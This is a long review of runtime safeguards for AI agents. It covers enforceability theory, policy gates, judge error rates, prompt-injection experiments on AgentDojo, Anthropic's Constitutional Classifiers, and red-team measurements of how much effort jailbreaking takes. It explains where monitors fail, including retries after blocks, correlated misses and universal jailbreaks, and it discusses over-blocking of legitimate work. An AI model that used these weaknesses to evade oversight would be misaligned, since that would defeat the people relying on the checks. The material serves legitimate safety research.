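Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce rules they call renewal properties, provided that a computer can check whether each finite sequence of actions is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an endless sequence is acceptable exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the sequence so far is acceptable. In the payments example, those are the points at which no payment is waiting for its confirmation. Every safety property is also a renewal property, so edit automata can enforce all the rules that halting can, as well as others.

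The method can fail when payments overlap. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent always proposes the next payment before the manager has confirmed the last one. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always waiting. Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can't enforce this kind of rule, using the example of a program that must eventually close everything it opens. An automaton could release each payment when its confirmation arrived, but that would change the order of the actions, and their strict definition of enforcement requires the automaton to output an acceptable sequence unchanged.

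A more serious problem is that some actions have to happen before anyone can judge them. An automaton can't hold back an email until it sees the reply, because no reply comes unless the email is sent. Similarly, if the confirmation is the supplier's receipt for the money, it won't arrive while the automaton is holding back the payment. Once the automaton lets the payment through, it can't undo the payment if no receipt comes.

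A manager can confirm a payment before the money moves, so the company can write a simpler rule that no payment goes out until a manager has approved it. This is a safety property, and an ordinary approval gate can enforce it. The rule doesn't ensure that suppliers will send receipts.

### Actions a safeguard can see but not stop

The company might try to make the receipt rule enforceable by adding a 24-hour deadline. A violation would then occur at a definite moment, which makes the rule a safety property, but a gate still couldn't enforce it because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Schneider noted that this problem with time limits disappears if the limit counts the program's own steps, since halting the program also stops the count.

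In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this observation into the theory by dividing actions into those a mechanism can prevent and those it can only observe. For example, a mechanism can only observe a clock tick, and most parts of a computer system can only observe an administrator's decision to change somebody's permissions. A rule is enforceable only if each violation occurs at an action the mechanism can prevent.

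A runtime safeguard can enforce some rules with time limits but not others. One rule forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. The safeguard can't prevent the failure or make time pass faster, but it can enforce the rule by refusing every login until enough time has passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of each request. The safeguard can't enforce this one, because if no delivery is made, the rule is broken by the passage of time, which the safeguard can't refuse.

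A gate can keep an agent from doing something, but it usually can't make the agent do something on time. For example, it can enforce "no payments for three hours after a fraud alert" but not "answer every supplier within three hours". The owner can set reminders and have a monitor report missed deadlines, but neither guarantees an answer.

### Ray's theorem for AI agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a July preprint, applies these ideas to AI agents that use tools. The gate in Ray's model can allow a proposed action, block it, or replace it with another. It has a record of the actions that took effect earlier, and it gets correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list.

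Ray sets a high standard for enforcement, requiring a gate to be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals, however malicious, gets a violation through. It is transparent if it leaves every action unchanged as long as the agent's proposals comply with the rule.

By the first theorem, a gate can meet this standard if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory, and can do enough arithmetic, to work out whether the next action would break the rule.

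The formal version needs some notation. *P* is the set of endless action sequences that the rule permits, and Good(*P*) is the set of finite sequences that could still grow into a permitted one. *T* stands for the tests the gate can apply to data such as amounts, and Π for the questions it gets answered. RA[*T*; Π] is the class of rules whose good sequences a register automaton can recognise, using those tests and answers. A register automaton is a machine with a finite set of states, a fixed number of memory slots and, in Ray's version, counters. For any rule that permits at least one sequence:

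a deterministic gate using *T* and Π can enforce *P* ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) is recognisable in RA[*T*; Π]

If the right-hand side holds, the gate is easy to build. It runs the register automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the automaton into a bad state.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless sequence whose every finite beginning could still be continued in a permitted way. For example, an agent might pay and never obtain a confirmation, although at every step one could still follow. A transparent gate has to allow each step of such a sequence, because the steps so far also begin a permitted one. It therefore lets the whole forbidden sequence through, so it is not sound.

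The theorem covers every possible sequence of proposals, so an agent can't get past the gate by retrying. Neither the power to replace actions nor randomness lets the gate enforce more rules. Asking a human helps in this model only if the human always returns a safe action, and Ray makes no claim about humans who make mistakes. These gates are strictly weaker than edit automata because they can't hold an action back and release it later.

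Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money, much like the payments agent, under three rules.

Under one rule, the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access. The gate needs to record only whether the user has done so. It can't prevent the revocation and doesn't need to, because only a later email would break the rule, and the gate can block that email.

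Another rule caps the total the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would push it over the cap. With a cap of $500 and $450 already paid to a supplier today, the gate blocks another $100 but allows $50. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could supply its own date could start a new total at any time. The gate also guarantees only the rule as written, so a fraudster with two accounts would count as two recipients and could receive up to twice the cap.

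The remaining rule forbids the assistant from emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is a simple lookup, but deciding whether a text contains personal data means judging what it says. An account number is easy to spot, but any neighbour would know who "the tenant above the bakery who is having surgery on Tuesday" is, even though the phrase contains no name or number.

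The rule on personal data is still a safety property, since the violation happens when the email goes out. The theorem applies to it only if the gate always learns correctly whether the text contains personal data, and in practice the answer comes from a fallible judge, often another language model. The cap and the revocation rule need no such judgement. For them the guarantee depends on correct software and accurate records, whereas for personal data the gate can be no better than its judge. (Ray's experiments concern fallible judges and do not test this theorem, which stands or falls with its proof.)

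Ray also asks whether a computer can check a set of rules in advance, for instance to find out whether the rules could ever block anything. In general it can't, because two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero are enough to imitate any computer program, so the question is as hard as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A computer can check the rules under certain restrictions, including that counters only go up and that rules compare them only with fixed limits. The daily cap and the revocation rule meet these restrictions. A cap on net spending, where refunds reduce the total, does not, though that alone doesn't make it impossible to check.

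### Rules about sequences

A safeguard can't apply the daily cap by looking at one payment alone, because whether $100 is allowed depends on what the agent has already paid that day. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a preprint from March 2026, argues that the agent violations organisations care about typically depend on earlier actions in this way. Reading a customer database is harmless on its own, and so is emailing someone outside the company, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking customer data. A permission system that checks each action separately can allow both and miss the leak, or block one and make the agent less useful.

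The paper describes a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path (the steps it has taken so far), *s* is the action it proposes next and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at who the agent is and what type of action it proposes. An instruction in a prompt is not a case of the function at all, since it makes bad paths less likely without checking any of them.

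The shared record matters when a violation involves two agents. Banks keep the staff who advise on a merger apart from the traders who could profit from knowing about it. An advisory agent might read the details of a pending deal and then delegate a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a record that covers both can show that information may have passed from one to the other.

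A gate can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it before every action. The summary might record the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a human has given approval and how many steps the agent has taken. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file uses the same technique, and it needs a machine with just two states. Many permission systems lack rules on sequences, though such rules are not a new problem for the theory.

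His point about secrets also applies to them. A ban on outside email once the agent has read the database can replace a ban on leaks, but it is stricter and would also stop the agent from ordering lunch. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests giving each outside message a graduated score instead, equal to the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read divided by the top level of the scale. If the most sensitive data the agent has read is level 3 on a five-level scale, every outside message scores 0.6, including the lunch order.

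The paper then combines the scores from all policies into the chance that the action breaks at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return a low score of 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40. As the paper acknowledges, a large set of policies could block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although several may be triggered by the same fact. The scores in the example system measure severity, and nobody has yet checked them against real violation rates. The paper reports no experiments. The example system is a product of Kyvvu, a company to which two of the paper's authors have ties.

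### Stopping a violation or finding it later

An organisation can set a rule to block violations or, as in AWS's logging mode, only record them. The owner may still see a record of an excessive payment in time to recover the money or stop the next payment.

Some organisations can only check an agent's actions afterwards. A company that rents an agent from an outside provider, for example, may receive its logs but be unable to intercept its actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats checking afterwards as a fallback for such cases, and says that such checks can't satisfy a regulation that requires prevention.

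That is clearly right for prevention, but some violations can only be found later. If a supplier's receipt for a payment is due within 24 hours and doesn't arrive in time, the log shows the missed deadline, even though no gate could have prevented it. Without a deadline, the log couldn't show a violation, because the receipt might still arrive. A deadline is worth setting even where nothing can enforce it, because a reviewer can then check whether it was met.

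### Which requirements belong at runtime?

The theorems apply to rules that somebody has already written precisely, and company policies seldom start out that way. Koch and Wellbrock propose a rougher test for deciding which requirements to enforce at runtime. It asks about four things:

- Observability: can the system detect the relevant event before or at the moment of action?
- Decidability: is the rule clear enough for software to apply without unacceptable ambiguity?
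- Timeliness: can the safeguard step in early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Attestability: if enforcement is imperfect, can somebody later reconstruct what happened from logs or other records?

Each answer is yes or no, depending on what is good enough for the system in question. With the initials standing for the four criteria, the test is:

*O* and *D* and *T* → consider enforcing the rule at runtime

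*A*, but not all of *O*, *D* and *T* → rely mainly on later audit

People handle rules that call for contested judgements. If the system can neither observe the key facts at runtime nor reconstruct them later, the organisation has to deal with the requirement in the design, for instance by choosing a different software supplier.

Koch and Wellbrock apply the test to five requirements for the purchasing agent in Koch's example. Koch rates how well a runtime safeguard could enforce each of these requirements.

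| Requirement | Placement by Koch and Wellbrock | Koch's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | Runtime | High |
| Purchases above a set amount need human approval | Runtime, with evidence kept for later review | High |
| The agent can reach only the systems it needs for purchasing | Design and runtime | High to medium |
| Supplier rankings are fair and open to challenge | Human judgement, with later audit | Low |
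| Every action that changes something can be traced and replayed | Later audit, with records captured at runtime | Medium to high |

A runtime safeguard can easily enforce the vendor rule, because it can hold each order while it checks the vendor against the approved list. It can also enforce the approval rule, because the amount is known before the order goes out. Control over access to other systems depends partly on design, since restricted credentials leave the safeguard less to check. For the replay requirement, the software must record each action as it happens, but only a later reviewer can establish whether the record is good enough to reconstruct what the agent did.

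Fairness fails as a runtime rule because it is not decidable. The system can observe a ranking and has time to hold it back, but people disagree about what would make it unfair. Some would call it unfair to favour a supplier that has delivered reliably for ten years, while others would call it prudent. The company could adopt a clearer rule, such as applying the same weights for price and delivery time to every supplier. A gate could check that, but the weights might still favour large firms. Koch warns against replacing a broad requirement with a misleading rule of thumb in this way.

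The company can still learn something about fairness from an evaluation. A tester could submit the same bid under two suppliers' names and see whether the ranking changes, or look for a pattern across hundreds of past rankings. Neither test settles what fairness requires, but both give the people who have to judge it much more evidence than a gate that looks at one ranking at a time.

A rule that passes the test can still go wrong in practice. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, the agent relies on an outdated vendor record and orders from a supplier that is no longer approved, because nothing checks the approved list when the order goes out. In another, a crude rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one the company needs for a legitimate emergency purchase. The rule should have sent that order to a person who could grant an exception.

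The test is a design proposal that Koch and Wellbrock drew from 24 sources they selected and coded by hand. They acknowledge that it involves judgement, and leave to future work the question of whether different people would classify the same requirement the same way.

In the clear cases, the test gives the same result as the theory. The rule that every payment eventually gets a confirmation is observable and precisely worded, but it fails on timeliness because there is never a right moment to step in. The rule on personal data is harder to classify. A gate can read the email and hold it in time, so the answer depends only on decidability, which here means how often the judge is wrong and how many errors the company can accept.

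## How reliable are runtime safeguards, and how is that measured?

A gate that screens outgoing email for personal data usually uses a judge to score each email, and its owner chooses the score at which it blocks. Lowering this threshold makes the gate miss fewer violations but wrongly block more permitted emails. A better judge can reduce both errors, but with any given judge, the owner has to trade one for the other. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that the information available to the gate determines the best trade-off any rule can achieve.

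A miss rate therefore means little without the false-block rate beside it. After all, a gate that blocks everything misses nothing.

### When violations are rare

Suppose a chat service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its gate catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones:

harmful requests blocked = 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless requests blocked = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

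About 99% of the blocked requests were harmless, and five harmful ones still got through. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because the service handles 99.9% of requests correctly with the gate and would handle 99.999% correctly without it.

Whether a safeguard is worth its false blocks depends on the harm it prevents. Most people would probably accept 10,000 wrongly refused questions to stop 95 requests for help with a chemical weapon, but not to stop 95 requests for rude poems. Each further catch may also bring more wrong refusals than the earlier ones did. If a lower threshold caught four more harmful requests and doubled the false-block rate, it would wrongly refuse about 2,500 more harmless questions for each additional catch.

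Testers usually measure a safeguard's rates of false blocks and misses on different data. Ordinary traffic contains plenty of harmless requests for measuring false blocks but too few harmful ones for measuring misses, and nobody has a list of the harmful requests the safeguard missed. Testers therefore write their own attacks, which may not resemble those of real users.

### When an agent takes many steps

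An agent gives a gate many chances to make a mistake. If the gate misses a share β of violations, and an agent attempts *H* violations one after another, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^*H*

If a gate misses 5% of violating steps and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 violating steps is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.26% per step.

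Most agents don't break a rule at every step. If each step has a chance *q* of being a violation, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. When one step in ten is a violation, the chance that the gate misses at least one in 20 steps falls to about 10%. False blocks add up in the same way. A gate that wrongly blocks 2% of permitted actions will interrupt about 64% of 50-step tasks.

These calculations assume that the gate's errors are independent. A gate that doesn't recognise a fraudster's account will probably miss all 20 payments to it. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one payment getting through would stay at 5%, but in that case all 20 would get through. The formulas also assume that a block doesn't change what the agent does next, which is often false.

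### Ray's experiments

Ray had 23 AI models act as judges and score the same 132 stored instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were users' ordinary tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray then set thresholds with a method that keeps the average miss rate below a chosen limit, provided that future attackers' goals resemble those in the sample. At a limit of 5%, the method blocked everything with every judge, because it had only half of the 35 attackers' goals to calibrate on, too few to guarantee 5% without blocking everything. At a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

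Ray also ran a closed-loop test, in which the gate actually intervenes and the agent reacts. A small AI agent ran through 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. One gate used a judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the other used a judge with 7 billion.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | none | 25.4% |
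| 7-billion gate | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion gate | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3-billion gate cut successful attacks by about 90%, far more than chance could explain. But it also blocked most of the agent's attempted actions, and the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The lighter 7-billion gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

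A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also stop many attacks, so the drop from 45 to 4 doesn't show that the 3-billion judge could recognise them. Another of Ray's tests gives some reason to doubt that it could. Ray showed judges pairs of cases with the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A 3-billion judge rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in about 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, while a 7-billion judge did so in about 97%. That test would favour the larger judge, yet the smaller one stopped far more attacks in the closed loop, probably because it blocked so readily.

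The gates also seem to have caused some attacks to succeed. Ray compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the 3-billion gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the 7-billion gate, the figures were 29 and 22. After a block, the agent has to do something else, and sometimes that is what the attacker wanted. Random variation between runs could account for some of these cases, though Ray takes them as proof that blocking changes what the agent does.

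The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so the percentages may not apply to the much stronger agents that companies now use. Blocking would still change what a stronger agent does next.

### What runs without the gate can't reveal

Researchers can test a gate on recorded runs without running the agent again. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through five general rules, one of which required an earlier approval for any payment. The rules fired on 70.1% of the attacks that had succeeded and on 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the payment rule fired on every payment, including legitimate ones.

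Kekatos and colleagues treat the 29.3% only as a proxy for how much blocking would interfere with agents' tasks, because an agent stopped at one step might have finished the task another way or might have given up. They think rules with so many false alarms are better suited to selecting runs for human review than to blocking.

Ray proves that no analysis of the same data can close this gap. Two payments agents could each pay a fraudster and finish when nothing stops them, and a judge could give their actions identical scores. If a gate blocks the payment, though, one agent might give up while the other tries to pay the fraudster's second account. Preventing every forbidden payment then takes one block for the first agent and two for the second. Because the logs of their runs without the gate are the same, no method that uses only those logs and the judge's scores can give the right number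 of blocks for both.

The proof rules out a general guarantee, though some predictions will still be right. If blocking an action doesn't affect what the agent does next, and steps are otherwise independent, the judge's scores on single actions are enough to predict how well a gate will work. A tester who knows how the agent responds to blocks can also calculate the gate's performance. But many agents respond to blocks, as the retries in Uchibeke's bank simulation showed.

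A gate can do better if it accounts for an agent's retries. Ray worked out the best possible gates for a two-step model of an agent that may retry. With the risk of a violation limited to 5%, a gate that remembered the whole episode had a cost of 0.55, compared with 1.14 for one that applied the same threshold at every step.

From these results Ray derives a minimum standard for reporting tests of runtime safeguards. Testers should:

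- describe the rules the gate enforces, the facts it gets from outside and the data it trusts;
- give the miss rate and false-block rate at which the gate is meant to operate;
- state whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it, and run the same tasks with and without the gate;
- for any guarantee, describe the data behind it, why future cases should resemble that data, and how much room it leaves for attackers.

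Many papers summarise a judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random violation above a random permitted action. Ray objects that the AUC averages over every possible threshold, while a deployed gate uses only one. An owner who can tolerate 5% misses and 10% false blocks needs to know whether the judge can meet both limits at the same threshold.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

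Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the runtime safeguards on a commercial model. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards for most harmful questions in a field.

Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming, but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version was about as robust on synthetic tests and refused much less. The accompanying paper by Sharma and colleagues, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), found that the classifiers added refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from real users and increased the computation needed to run the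 model by 23.7%. The red-teaming result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different versions of the system. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty to break the classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes the successor, which has two stages. A linear probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, checks every conversation as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, and the system then combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe refuses nothing itself. Combining the scores also helps because the errors of the probe and the classifier overlap less than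 those of two ordinary classifiers.

The team tested four designs by paying red-teamers to try to get answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
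|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the drop in added compute. The final system adds only 3.5% as much compute as the older design did. If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as Anthropic reported in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%.

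At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the final system would refuse 5,000 requests in 10 million, compared with 38,000 at the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that drop must have causes other than the new design, such as where the team set the threshold, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two intermediate designs.

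Its 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured in a shadow deployment, which logs decisions without acting on them. The rate includes both correct and incorrect flags, but harmful requests are probably rare, so nearly all of the flags could be false.

The final system may be harder to break than the older design, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but red-teamers learn from their failures. The designs also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and the prize rules partway through.

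Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find and got answers to at least six of the eight. The researchers define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, so this attack arguably counts.

They also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 stored conversations from red-teamers, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. People had written those attacks against other systems and had no chance to adapt them, so the test may understate how often adapted attacks would succeed. A footnote reports that nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all the questions against the design with two separate classifiers, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial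 effort and automated tools.

### How much effort a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), so it makes sense to measure how hard each safeguard is to break. AISI also found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. A UK government press release from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

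In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. On one model, though, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributed the gains to developers' effort and investment, such as adding separate classifiers.

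The 40-fold improvement therefore applies to the models with the strongest safeguards and the requests their developers worked hardest to block. It also measures how long skilled testers take to find a bypass. Other attackers can need less time, because they can copy a published universal jailbreak until the developer fixes the problem.

In May 2026, AISI's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is close to the seven hours Davies had reported earlier, but the models and perhaps the requests were different, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

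*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested the models under the same conditions and found that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less to jailbreak. A cost of $14,000 might deter a casual attacker, but not a hostile government.

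FAR.AI's result covers only its own attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone else has found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article also warns that narrower jailbreaks can be dangerous, citing an alleged one for cyber misuse that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would miss a narrower one like this.

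### Whether checks help agents finish their tasks

Ray's stricter gate made an agent less useful, but a gate can also improve an agent's performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested deterministic gates, short programs that look up a booking in an airline's database before letting an agent change the booking. On 50 customer service tasks, the gates raised the success rate of an agent running on GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second, larger set of runs on the same tasks showed almost the same gain.

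The airline's software will carry out a cancellation that policy forbids, as in Im's example, and the task then fails without an error message. A gate blocks the cancellation and sends the agent a message explaining the rejection, so the agent can try again. That message may account for part of the gain, but Reddy and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of the block.

The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Across several models and settings, agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, because the gate checked the booking itself.

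Most of the benefit came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 requests, all correctly. But deterministic software can also give the same wrong answer every time. A gate for baggage changes blocked 42 requests, of which 40 were legitimate.

In a retail version of the test, the shop's own software already refused forbidden changes, so the gates had little to add. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates. The difference could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a programming error in a gate. With the stronger GPT-5.2 as the agent, the airline gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the agent did worse on three tasks where the gates intervened.

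In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result on similar tasks. Their gate was a language model that read each proposed action and sent rejected ones back to the agent with an explanation. They ran 2,970 episodes with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and counted a success as safe only if the agent also followed every procedure, such as checking the customer's identity.

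In the retail tasks, the gate for GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94% of the rule-breaking actions that the agent proposed. Yet the agent completed fewer than 1% of the tasks both correctly and safely, and fewer than 5% in most of the other set-ups. Overall success barely changed, but the agents with gates used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that determine a model's running cost), partly because this design also added a planning step.

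Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B in retail involved invented identifiers, such as a made-up customer number. An audit found these in 93.7% of its retail episodes. The 94% interception rate is hard to reconcile with that unless it refers to a narrower set of violations, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all violations the gate stopped. The gate also let an action through after rejecting it three times, but this happened in only 28 episodes, too few to explain the result.

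Several differences could explain why Reddy's gates helped and Sah's mostly did not. A program that looks up the booking is more reliable than a small language model reading a conversation, at least for rules that can be checked against the database. Sah and colleagues themselves recommend a deterministic check that every identifier came from an earlier lookup. They also used a stricter measure of success. Reddy measured only the final state of the database, so an agent could count as successful even if it skipped an identity check.

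The research on runtime safeguards is not settled. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. They note that nobody has replicated Sah's main result. A study of household agents found that runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, but that result also comes from a single study, and the guarantees of such systems cover only single steps or short sequences.

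### Harm prevented in real use

All of these tests measure how a safeguard handles attacks or tasks that someone chose. The UK government's press release describes AISI's findings as coming from "controlled tests, not real-world use". The harm a safeguard prevents is the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it, and nobody can observe both for the same request.

The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how much harm a safeguard prevents. In the example with 10 million requests, the gate blocked about 10,095, of which 95 were harmful. Some of the people who sent those 95 might never have acted on the answer. Others might have rephrased the question until it worked, or taken it to a model with weaker safeguards, which FAR.AI's results suggest would be easy to find. The count could also be too low, since it leaves out people who didn't try because they expected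 a refusal.

A company could test the gate on a payments agent by turning it on for a random half of its accounts and only logging its decisions for the rest. It could cap the possible losses and compare how much money each group lost and how many legitimate payments failed. A developer can't ethically run the same experiment on safeguards against weapons misuse, because it would leave half its users unguarded, and the harm is so rare that even a large experiment would probably detect no difference. The developer could still publish what its reviewers found in a sample of flagged conversations, and how often people whose requests were blocked got an answer by trying again.

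Developers rarely publish either kind of comparison. Cunningham and colleagues ran their new system on a month of traffic, where it flagged requests without blocking them. They reported how many requests it flagged, but not how many of those were harmful.

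## How do developers use evaluation results to choose safeguards and decide on release?

A developer must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how much harm its safeguards will prevent. Several large AI companies have written policies for this decision, called frontier safety frameworks, which link levels of dangerous capability to the protections a model must have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three such policies, found that they call for evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. The three policies also set conditions for halting development and release if the protections prove insufficient.

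### From a threat model to a release

For chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. One threat model in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) concerns individuals or small groups with limited resources who use AI to obtain known kinds of weapons.

Anthropic then sets a capability threshold, the level at which a model could give such people serious help, and tests its models against it. In the February report, Claude Opus 4.6 was highly knowledgeable in biology and chemistry, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker. Anthropic therefore kept Sonnet 4 under its basic protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and Opus 4.6 under the stricter ASL-3.

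ASL-2 includes training the model to avoid harmful answers and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. ASL-3 adds classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, manual vetting of customers who want an exemption from the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic tests these safeguards too, by paying outsiders to break the classifiers and by searching for universal jailbreaks already in circulation. Finally, it judges the remaining risk, which it rated "very low but not negligible" for this threat.

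The report also covers a threshold that Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 had not yet reached, the ability to help well-resourced teams create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The report's summary lists only continued capability testing as a mitigation for this threat. The classifiers for known weapons would probably catch some of the relevant requests, but a mistaken test result still matters more here because the result is the reason Anthropic added no other safeguards.

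Because tests are better at revealing a capability than at ruling one out, developers can leave a safety margin below a threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold margin for growth in training scale. According to Anthropic (2026), a review of the policy's first year found that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and the company had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal and changed its procedures.

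### Acting before there is proof

Several times since 2025, developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) notes Anthropic's warning in February 2025 that its next model might well need ASL-3 protections. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those protections. It had ruled out that earlier models had reached the capability threshold that requires them. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of those with only the internet.

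Anthropic had published its four-layer design for the ASL-3 safeguards seven months earlier. The layers were access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and procedures for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. The company had therefore chosen the safeguards before it had a test result that required them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up entirely new routes, so it needs safeguards during development.

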